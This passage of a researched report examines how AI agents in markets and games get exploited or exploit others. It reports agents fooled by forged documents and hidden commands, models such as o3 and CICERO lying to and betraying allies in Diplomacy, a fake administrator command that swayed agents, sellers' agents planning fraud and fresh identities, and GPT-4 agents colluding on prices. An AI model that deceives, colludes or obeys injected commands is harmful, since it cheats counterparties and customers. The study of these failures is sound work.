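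Limits on authority matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each false claim independently has a 1 percent chance of fooling an agent, someone who makes 140 attempts has about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent can give away no more than $20 of stock a day without a person's approval, a successful lie costs at most $20 that day, even if the agent completely believes it.

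Such a limit has to cover every way of losing money. In the later version of Project Vend, Claudius had no direct access to a payment system, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. But Claudius and Seymour could still grant refunds and credits. The person or program that approves exceptions also has to be harder to fool than the agent. The forged papers that convinced Claudius also convinced Seymour.

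*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, treats an agent's integrity, the authorisation of its payments and trust between agents as separate problems. An attack can start with one and cause harm through another. For example, a hidden command may corrupt an agent's reasoning and lead the agent to send a payment that looks valid because it comes from the right account.

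The same deception also does more harm as an agent gains independence. Mao and colleagues describe four levels, from agents that only give advice to agents that manage money without anyone approving individual transactions. When a false claim fools an adviser, its principal can still reject the bad recommendation, but a fully independent agent may send the money before anyone notices the mistake. Some payments, including many made on blockchains, can't be reversed.

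## What happens in diplomacy and in the sharing of common resources?

In dealings among three or more parties, an agent can recruit a trusting partner against a third party and then abandon that partner. Some language models have won board games this way. When agents share a resource, one that takes too much can ruin it for the others and sometimes for itself. Newer models are not consistently better at avoiding either problem. The evidence comes from games and simulations.

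### Recruited and then dropped

Suppose three shops must divide a $90 rebate by majority vote. An equal split would give each $30. The first shop's agent suggests to the second shop's agent that their shops take $45 each and leave the third with nothing, and the second agrees. Before the vote, the first agent offers $20 to the third, which now expects nothing and accepts. Their two votes give the first shop $70, the third $20 and the second nothing.

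The second agent treated a promise as a finished deal. By agreeing, it also weakened the bargaining position of the third shop, which would probably not have settled for $20 while it still expected $30. An agent in the bicycle sale can always protect itself by walking away, but here the other two can make a deal at its expense, so refusing to join any coalition is not safe either. The second agent needed a binding agreement, or a partner that would still need its vote later.

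### CICERO

Players in the board game Diplomacy have to rely on each other's promises. *AI Diplomacy*, the site of a 2025 project by the media company Every, explains the rules. Seven players each control a great power in the Europe of 1901, and the first to hold 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. The players negotiate, then secretly write orders that take effect together. Each army or fleet has a strength of 1, and a neighbouring unit can add 1 by supporting it. An attack by one unit on a lone defender therefore fails unless another unit supports it. When an ally provides that support, the attacker gets the territory immediately, while the ally gets only a promise of help later.

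In 2022, Meta introduced CICERO, which combined a language model with a planning program. It played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an online league and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than once. Its designers wanted it to be largely honest and never to betray an ally intentionally. *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* (Cross, 2026) reports that CICERO still made promises it did not intend to keep and broke alliances when doing so helped it. Some of its broken promises may have been changes of plan rather than lies, since it could revise its moves after sending a message. Its ranking is weak evidence that deceit helps a player win, because a later analysis attributed its success mainly to better strategy, not to its communication.

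A related agent, Diplodocus, played a version of Diplomacy without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), expert players describe how its opening moves committed it fully to one alliance. One of them still avoids the full opening because it feels "uncomfortably committal". Such moves are harder to fake than messages, but they leave the agent exposed if its partner doesn't reciprocate.

### Language models play Diplomacy

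The AI Diplomacy project had 18 general-purpose models play Diplomacy, seven at a time. Its makers' summary on Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy* says that OpenAI's o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Alex Duffy, who built the game, described a match in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when o3 persuaded Gemini's ally, Claude, to join a coalition against it. o3 had promised a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. It then turned on Claude, eliminated it and won. The makers mention only "countless games", so these examples don't establish how often such behavior occurs.

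Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Its score was the number of years it survived, up to 25, plus the number of supply centres it held, plus a bonus for winning early. France would score 39 if it lasted to the end with 14 centres, and 10 if it was eliminated after ten years.

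o3 averaged 41.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, which are too close to separate. The lowest score was 29.4, for the small Gemma 3 12B. When the researchers removed the messages, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suspect that o3's good relations with other players had made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, o3 was more restrained here than in the match that Duffy described.

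Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. The models broke 66 to 76 percent of their promises to support another player's units and 60 to 78 percent of their promises to attack together, but only 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral. An agent that relies on an ally's support therefore relies on a kind of promise that these models usually broke. Some of the breaches were probably mistakes, because the count included failures to act and 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid.

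Breaking more promises did not clearly lead to higher scores. Kimi K2 broke 51 percent of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent, yet their scores were about the same. Peaceful play is not necessarily a sign of goodwill. Devstral-Small often left its units where they were, but when the researchers told it to play aggressively, it won nine games out of ten instead of three.

In a separate test, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey's agent had one round of messages to change their minds. Lies worked in 11 percent of attempts. A fake administrator's command worked in 31 percent and produced larger shifts in allegiance. Sincere apologies also did better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Mistral-Small was the only model tested as a recipient, so stronger models may be harder to sway.

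*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for habits that change while a model trains on Diplomacy. After reading the games, a language model suggested that one such habit was using diplomatic messages to mask aggressive intentions. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to outlast the good one. Patel found that the models could conspire together and expose conspiracies, but were still limited in long-term planning. Because the rules require the evil team to lie, the game measures how well models deceive but not how readily they choose to.

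### One lake, five fishing boats

A common-pool resource is one that several users draw from and that can run out, such as a fishery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which agents share such resources. In its main scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

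When the lake is full, the agents can keep catching 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, because the remaining 50 tons double back to 100. If one agent takes 20 tons a month and the others keep taking 10, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third. The others can prevent this by cutting their catch to 7.5 tons each. The table gives catches over 12 months and assumes that, if the fish run out, the agents share what is left in proportion to what each tried to catch.

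| | Greedy agent | Each of the other four | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 tons | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| One takes 20, the others stay at 10 | 53 | 27 | 160 |
| One takes 20, the others cut to 7.5 | 240 | 90 | 600 |

If the others give way, each loses 30 tons and the greedy agent doubles its catch, but if they do not, each loses 93 tons. A greedy agent can therefore profit, much as an extorter does, when its neighbours sensibly give way, but it ruins itself if they don't.

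### GovSim and its replication

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and two equivalent scenarios, with five runs of each. Most models used up the resource within the first month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 53 percent of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 percent. Asking agents in the prompt to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped.

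The researchers also added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit to groups of four GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that survived fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average catch fell from 66 to 35 tons. That average does not separate the newcomer's catch from the other agents'. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per set-up. The models that had also been in the original study passed or failed as they had before. They then mixed DeepSeek-V3, which managed the lake almost perfectly, with GPT-4o-mini, which took 20 tons at the first opportunity.

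| Group | Average months survived | Average catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Five DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 |
| Four DeepSeek-V3, one GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 96 |
| Three DeepSeek-V3, two GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43 |
| Two DeepSeek-V3, three GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 24 |
| Five GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 |

GPT-4o-mini was careless rather than determined to exploit anyone. It agreed to take less when the others could object, but the agents could not talk until after the first harvest. When the other four agents were GPT-4-turbo instead of DeepSeek-V3, the fish stock collapsed after 3.7 months on average with just one GPT-4o-mini in the group. In a group of five GPT-4-turbo agents, each had caught the full 120 tons.

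One possible reason is that a group has to take less than its normal share for a while after someone overfishes. After a month in which the agents catch 60 tons, the lake holds only 80, and the safe catch is 8 tons each. If all five go back to the usual 10, which was safe when the lake was full, they empty the lake in the fourth month.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

In a public goods game, agents decide how much to put into a shared pot instead of how much to take out. Suppose four agents have 100 points each, and the pot doubles before they divide it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 200 points. If only one keeps its 100, it ends up with 250 and the others get 150 each. If nobody contributes, each has 100.

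Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran a single-round game of this kind 100 times with each model. Reasoning models contributed less often than non-reasoning models.

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% |
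| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% | 93% |

Reasoning also lowered cooperation within a single model. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before choosing, it contributed 33 percent of the time. But Claude's drop was small, so reasoning does not have to lead to free-riding.

In mixed groups that played ten rounds, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents because it benefited from their contributions, but GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. Groups of four GPT-4o agents finished with an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. A principal would prefer its agent to be the only free-rider in a generous group, but if every principal chooses o1, they all earn less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

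In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. They defined free-riding as contributing a quarter of one's tokens or less. The four ordinary models never free-rode, while o1-mini did so 69 percent of the time and o1-preview 51 percent, although the o1-preview figure comes from a single run. The newer o3-mini free-rode 7 percent of the time at low reasoning effort, never at medium effort and 30 percent of the time at high effort, again in a single run.

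### Do newer models behave differently?

Cooperation can rise or fall from one model generation to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. A company that upgrades its agent can therefore greatly change how often the agent cooperates without intending to.

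A model's overall cooperation rate also doesn't show when it cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most early rounds but never in the tenth and last, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round, which makes it a better partner but also easier to exploit. Models that cooperated more did not demand less when bargaining, so a cooperative agent isn't necessarily a soft negotiator.

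Power also changes behaviour. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool that doubled each round up to a cap. In some versions, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss", with the same harvest limit as the others, or a "king", which could take everything that was left. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

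| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini did well here among equals, although it had emptied the lake in GovSim. Borah's agents also earned money from what they left in the pool, which made restraint more attractive. GPT-5 preserved the pool until one copy had unlimited access, so a test among equals would have missed the danger. Even in the runs Borah examined closely where the pool survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round, when they took a large share.

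Training agents for the good of a group may not be enough either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards. Partway through training, a small version contributed 81 percent of its endowment in a public goods game. Fifty training steps later it contributed 31 percent, and its contributions only partly recovered. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training. In a game with a choice of pools, the agents kept much of their money or gave it to their own team, and the pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1 percent.

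### Treaties, computing capacity and power grids

None of these experiments involved agents negotiating a real treaty, sharing a real computing cluster or running a real grid. Field evidence on exploitation is missing for all three uses.

The game Diplomacy is a poor model of most treaties because it rewards a single winner and permits lying. A treaty can benefit every country that signs it, and governments can inspect one another and remember a betrayal for decades. The study of how bargaining scales with capability included treaties, with mixed results for the weaker side. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) is a closer test of statecraft. It placed leading models in a simulated nuclear crisis where they could announce one intention and act on another, and they attempted deception and intimidation. This shows that models can bluff in a fictional crisis, but not that they would do so while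 advising a foreign ministry.

Shared computing capacity also differs from a fishery in that unused processor time is lost, so using less today does not make more available tomorrow. Greedy agents would mostly cause queues, and the cluster's operator can limit each user automatically. The fishery is a better comparison for a reserve that takes time to refill.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shared energy reserve. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 acted as households that generated solar power by day and needed electricity at night. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity running. They could store energy, cut their demand, or draw on the reserve, which refilled fastest when it was moderately full.

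All three models preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, they drew the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds and later had less electricity themselves. The researchers calculated that even selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given reasonable weight to later rounds, so the models' failure was closer to short-sightedness than greed.

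The agents in this simulation could not talk or see what the others had taken. A real grid has meters, prices and human operators, any of which might prevent the problem, and the researchers describe their reserve as an abstraction, not a model of power flows. The wording of a task can also affect how agents behave. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but described it as a shared house where agents had to remove rubbish, and most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable for the full year. A grid operator therefore could not assume that an agent that passed one of these tests would behave the same way if the job were described differently.

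## What happens to a market when many of its agents can be exploited?

When many agents in a market are exploitable, their principals lose money, but the market as a whole may not. Some of what they lose goes to the other side. The rest is waste, such as failed sales, good products that nobody trusts enough to buy, and spending on stronger agents that cancel each other out. In theory, a seller can take almost everything from a buyer that uses a common kind of learning algorithm while wasting almost nothing. Simulated markets of language-model agents have produced more waste, including fraud and ruinous price wars.

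### Transfers, waste and prices

In the bicycle sale, paying $99 instead of $80 transfers $19 from the buyer to the seller, while a failed sale wastes the whole $40 surplus. Suppose each side spends $5 on a stronger agent to avoid such losses, and the new agents agree on $80. The buyer and seller again split the surplus equally, but together they are $10 poorer, much like the firms whose owners both hired tough managers.

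Exploitable agents can also change the price that other buyers face. Suppose a shop gets its bicycles for $60 each and 100 buyers' agents visit it. Careless agents pay any price up to $100, while careful ones refuse to pay more than $80 because they can get a similar bicycle elsewhere. At $80, the shop sells 100 bicycles and makes a profit of $2,000. At $99, it sells only to the careless agents but makes $39 on each bicycle, so it does better if at least 52 of the agents are careless. The careful agents then have to go elsewhere. If fewer than 52 are careless, the careful agents keep the price at $80 for everybody.

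High profits should attract new shops, which would normally bring prices down, though less so if agents keep accepting the first proposal they receive.

### How a seller can exploit a buyer that learns

Companies that buy the same thing thousands of times, such as advertising space, may let an algorithm learn from experience what to bid. A common way to judge such an algorithm is by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned per round by sticking to the best single option:

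regret = (total payoff of the best fixed option − the algorithm's total payoff) / number of rounds

A no-regret algorithm's regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other side does. Many standard ones are also mean-based, that is, they rarely choose an option whose total payoff so far is well below the best. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proved that a seller can take nearly all the value from a mean-based buyer.

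In their example, converted here into dollars, an item is worth $25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter, an average of $50. The item sells every time at a fixed price of $25, half the time at $50 and a quarter of the time at $100. Each of these prices earns the seller an average of $25 a round, or $30,000 over 1,200 rounds, and no other fixed price earns more.

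Now suppose the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges $100 for the last 600. The buyer sees the price only after deciding whether to take the item, so it relies on its past results. It keeps a separate record for each of the three values.

| Item's value to the buyer | First 600 rounds (free) | Last 600 rounds ($100) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Gains $100 each time | Keeps buying and breaks even |
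| $50 | Gains $50 each time | Keeps buying and loses $50 each time, until its earlier gains are gone |
| $25 | Gains $25 each time | Loses $75 each time and stops after about 200 rounds, when its gains run out |

The seller makes 400 sales, one in each of the first 200 expensive rounds and one in half of the remaining 400. At $100 each, they bring in $40,000, a third more than the best fixed price would have. The buyer keeps paying $100 for something worth $50 because the free rounds still make buying look profitable on average. Its algorithm also meets the no-regret standard, because when the item was worth $50, buying earned nothing overall, the same as never buying.

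The seller can earn even more by offering several possible bids, each with its own cheap and expensive periods. Braverman and colleagues show how to time these periods so that the buyer takes the item in every round but gains almost nothing. Over enough rounds, the seller's revenue approaches the item's full value to the buyer, which is $60,000 in the example. The seller does not need to know how often each value occurs or adjust its plan along the way. Since the buyer gets the item every time, this is almost a pure transfer of value from buyer to seller. A fixed price of $50 would waste more value, because half of the rounds would end without a sale.

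A sensible person might soon stop paying $100 for something worth $50, although a buyer in the middle of the sale cannot be sure whether the high price is permanent or temporary. A more serious limitation is that the scheme needs a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth, which never makes sense in many ordinary auctions. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still profit by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later. In the example, one such auction would earn $35,000. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the full extraction result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

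### Learning rules that resist this

In the example, the buyer mistakenly kept buying when it valued the item at $50, even after it had learned to stop when it valued the item at $25. Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less. A seller facing that algorithm can do essentially no better than charge the best fixed price.

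A more general protection is to have no swap regret. For each option, swap regret measures how much more the algorithm would have earned by choosing some other option every time it chose that one. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that an algorithm with no swap regret in effect starts a new record when it switches options, so old gains cannot offset new losses. In a standard two-player game, an opponent facing such an algorithm gains nothing in the long run by changing its strategy over time. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds that every no-regret algorithm with this protection must also have no swap regret.

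The protection can take a very long time to take effect, and Hartline notes that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions. The protection also does not guarantee a fair share. If a seller knows that an item is always worth $100 to the buyer, it can charge $99 in every round, and a buyer with no swap regret will learn to pay it. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) also describes contract settings in which both sides earn more when the learner uses an exploitable algorithm.

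Protecting each agent separately may not protect a whole market. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace whose owner can study the sellers' pricing algorithms and design rules to take more of their profit. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group. The researchers found algorithms that protect all the sellers if everyone uses them, but each algorithm has to calculate an equilibrium in every round. They also proved that no fast method can provide this protection in every game, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. Sellers could avoid the problem by sharing secret random numbers, but competitors may not trust one another enough, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

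These results apply to algorithms with a known learning rule, such as those that bid for advertisements. Language models don't follow such a rule when they bargain, so evidence about them has to come from experiments.

### Sellers that plan to cheat and return

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market with ten seller agents and ten buyer agents, all running on GPT-4o. Over ten rounds, sellers decided whether to supply high or low quality and which quality to advertise. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying and could then rate the seller. The platform fixed prices at $8 for products advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low quality.

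| Product | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised honestly | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| Low quality, advertised honestly | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 | $2 |

Compared with selling a low-quality product honestly, lying about it takes $5 from the buyer and gives it to the seller, so nothing is wasted. But if the seller would otherwise have supplied high quality, it gains only $2 and the buyer loses $8, so $6 is wasted. The same $6 is lost on each sale if buyers stop believing claims of high quality, because sellers then have no reason to supply it and each sale creates $2 instead of $8, even though nobody is cheated. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970 as a market for "lemons", or bad used cars.

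The researchers asked the sellers' agents about their plans before they acted. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. On average, 63.4 percent planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, and 43.4 percent planned to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. Human sellers do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44 percent before those sellers left the site.

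The agents cheated less than these plans might suggest. Only about 13 percent of the products sold were low-quality goods advertised as high quality. Sellers had little reason to protect their reputations, because buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all. A seller interested only in profit would therefore have cheated in every round.

In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit that went to the buyer, minus a $1 fee, if the claim proved false. Fraudulent sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run, sellers' profits rose by 32 percent and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Both sides could benefit because honest sales of good products create more surplus. But in a test where messages about a price war put pressure on sellers, fraud was about as common with deposits as without them.

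### Price wars and fake identities

Agents can also damage a market without cheating. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five firms sell the same product for a simulated year. Each unit cost a firm $1, and each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. All the firms in a given market ran on the same model.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
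|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until they were selling at a loss. Customers benefited at first, but the surviving firms then charged far more than the Claude firms did. The results were worse when customers could compare prices more easily. When they compared all five firms, more than 65 percent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five were told to keep their prices above cost. The simulation may exaggerate the danger, since it taxed 5 percent of each firm's cash every day, leaving firms little money to survive a price war.

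A second simulation had 12 sellers of used cars, some controlled by a single fraudster. When one of the fraudster's identities got too many bad reviews, a new one with a good initial rating replaced it. With three fake sellers, fraud brought in less than 5 percent of sales revenue. With nine, it brought in between 10 and 17 percent, and the number of bids fell from about ten to six a round. Some of that fall was sensible caution, because only three honest sellers remained. When half of the sellers were fake, telling buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's reputation reduced the fraudster's share of revenue by roughly 30 percent.

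Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for both markets. As a firm, it learned to keep its price steady while others cut theirs, and the share of its untrained rivals that survived rose from zero to 68 percent. But the training markets lasted 32 days instead of a year. As a buyer, it detected 92 percent of fake sellers, up from 88 percent before training, but it still mistrusted many honest ones and passed them up.

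The trained model ranked first of 20 models on the researchers' score for market health, scoring 0.79 against 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had trained it to do well on the same kind of score, which makes the result less impressive. The score also rewards stable prices and profits, which are not always good for customers. In the training market, prices settled near $2 for a product that cost $1 to supply. Some of the difference pays for overheads, but firms that refuse to follow one another's price cuts can also overcharge together.

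### Price-fixing as extraction by a group

Sellers who keep prices high together extract from their customers as a group. They also waste surplus, because some customers who would have bought at a competitive price no longer buy. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. Prices still rose above the competitive level.

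Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. Agents whose instructions stressed profit earned nearly as much as a monopolist that owned both firms. Agents told that lower prices usually sell more products charged less, though still more than the competitive price. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one, it set higher prices. An August 2026 version of the research reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

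Such collusion can be fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar markets with agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied how alike the sellers were.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
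| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Five patient agents barely raised prices, which fits with *Agent Bazaar*, where most five-firm markets failed to sustain profitable prices. But unequal agents can still collude. When the two sellers ran on models of different sizes, the larger model led and the smaller one followed, and prices stayed almost as high as between equal models.

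Hartline points out that competition law focuses on explicit agreements, so sellers that reach high prices without one may be acting legally. He also argues that a seller whose algorithm has no swap regret is behaving competitively. This property, which also protects a learning buyer from manipulation, could therefore help a regulator identify sellers that are not colluding.

### Cheaper markets or wider gaps?

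Despite these dangers, agents could make markets work better for most people. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that agents can greatly reduce transaction costs, the costs of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once and keep looking long after a person would give up. It could also give someone who buys a home once a decade the bargaining experience of someone who buys one every day.

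Suppose sellers' prices for a bicycle are equally likely to be anywhere from $70 to $100. A person who asks one seller pays $85 on average, while a basic agent that asks five and takes the lowest price pays $75. A better agent that asks nine pays $73, only $2 less, so the basic agent would get most of the benefit of searching. In bargaining, however, an agent's success depends on how it compares with its counterparty. A buyer with a basic agent could save $10 by searching and then lose some of that saving when bargaining with a seller who has a stronger agent.

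Sellers would also respond. If every buyer's agent contacts five sellers, sellers have to handle five enquiries for each sale, and some may stop answering. They may also make their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues describe both problems, congestion and price obfuscation, and leave open whether agents will make people better off overall.

*Agentic Inequality* focuses more on who gets the gains. A large company can run many agents at once, train them on its own data and use the resulting profits to extend its lead. A customer who can afford only a basic subscription may get a less reliable agent and have fewer alternatives when it fails. But the paper also accepts that cheap, capable agents could narrow gaps by giving people expertise they could not otherwise afford and by helping small firms compete with large ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves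 open whether this new inequality would be worse than existing kinds.

### How much are people losing now?

The total loss depends partly on how many people use agents to buy things. The August 2026 revision of *Agentic Inequality* describes AI agents as still at an early stage of deployment, though their use may have grown since. On the selling side, Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

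None of the experiments measures how much exploitable agents cost people in total. Project Deal found price gaps of about $2.50 an item, but multiplying that by the number of purchases agents make would not give the cost to society, because the extra money one person paid went to another. It also would not show whether users were worse off for having an agent. Estimating the total loss would require records of real negotiations, including those that ended without a sale, and a comparison with similar people who bargained for themselves.

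## Who bears the loss, and what would protect users?

When an agent agrees to a bad price, its principal usually bears the loss. The deal generally binds the principal, who can get money back only if somebody else broke a rule, for example by lying. Existing safeguards are better at preventing unauthorised spending than bad prices within the budget.

Suppose a buyer's agent reveals its $100 limit and then pays a shop $99 for the bicycle. The buyer learns the price from the receipt.

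### When the deal binds

In most of the US, a purchase by a buyer's AI agent can form a contract. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that covers purchases by software. Under the main rule in Minnesota's version, which the state's Revisor of Statutes publishes as *Automated Transactions*, two parties' agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did.

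The Act lets people cancel a purchase if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system and had no chance to prevent or correct it, such as typing 10 instead of 1 at a checkout with no confirmation page. They must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule is narrower than the Future of Privacy Forum suggests when it says that people can cancel a purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error.

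If the buyer's own agent makes the mistake, the ordinary law of mistake applies. The buyer is more likely to get relief if the shop had reason to know something was wrong. An order for 100 bicycles from someone who had asked about one might qualify, but paying $99 for a single bicycle almost certainly would not.

In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on AI liability in England and Wales. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the statement does not cover how AI systems form contracts.

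### What the buyer could claim

Hard bargaining is legal, so the buyer has no claim against the shop just for charging what the buyer's agent admitted it could pay. That changes if the shop's agent invented a rival bidder at $98. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied it. The guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), but the consumer law behind it is. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CMA can order redress and fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

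In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already prohibits misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine some offenders up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

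It is less clear how well such rules protect someone whose agent does the shopping. A false claim hidden in a listing may fool the agent without any person reading it. A court would then have to decide whether deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the consumer. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, lists AI shopping agents among the subjects of the proposed Act. But Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say the protection it offers in relation to AI agents still needs careful study.

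The buyer could also blame the company that provided the agent. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI, and negligence law to matter mostly where no contract settles the question. The provider's contract terms may put all the responsibility on the user, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a US court might refuse to enforce terms that go too far.

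Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. That may help a company that supplied only the underlying model, but it is a weaker defence for one that sells a shopping agent, because researchers have repeatedly shown that such agents reveal budgets and overpay.

The marketplace is usually not a party to the sale, so to hold it responsible, the buyer would have to show that the marketplace itself did something wrong, such as hiding that the shop had paid for a better position. The bank may not be able to help much either. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

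The main texts differ in legal force.

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| US: Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Binding in the states that have adopted it |
| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Binding |
| UK: CMA guidance on AI agents | Not binding |
| England and Wales: UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement | Not law, though English judges have adopted earlier statements by the Taskforce |
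| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force, through each country's national law |
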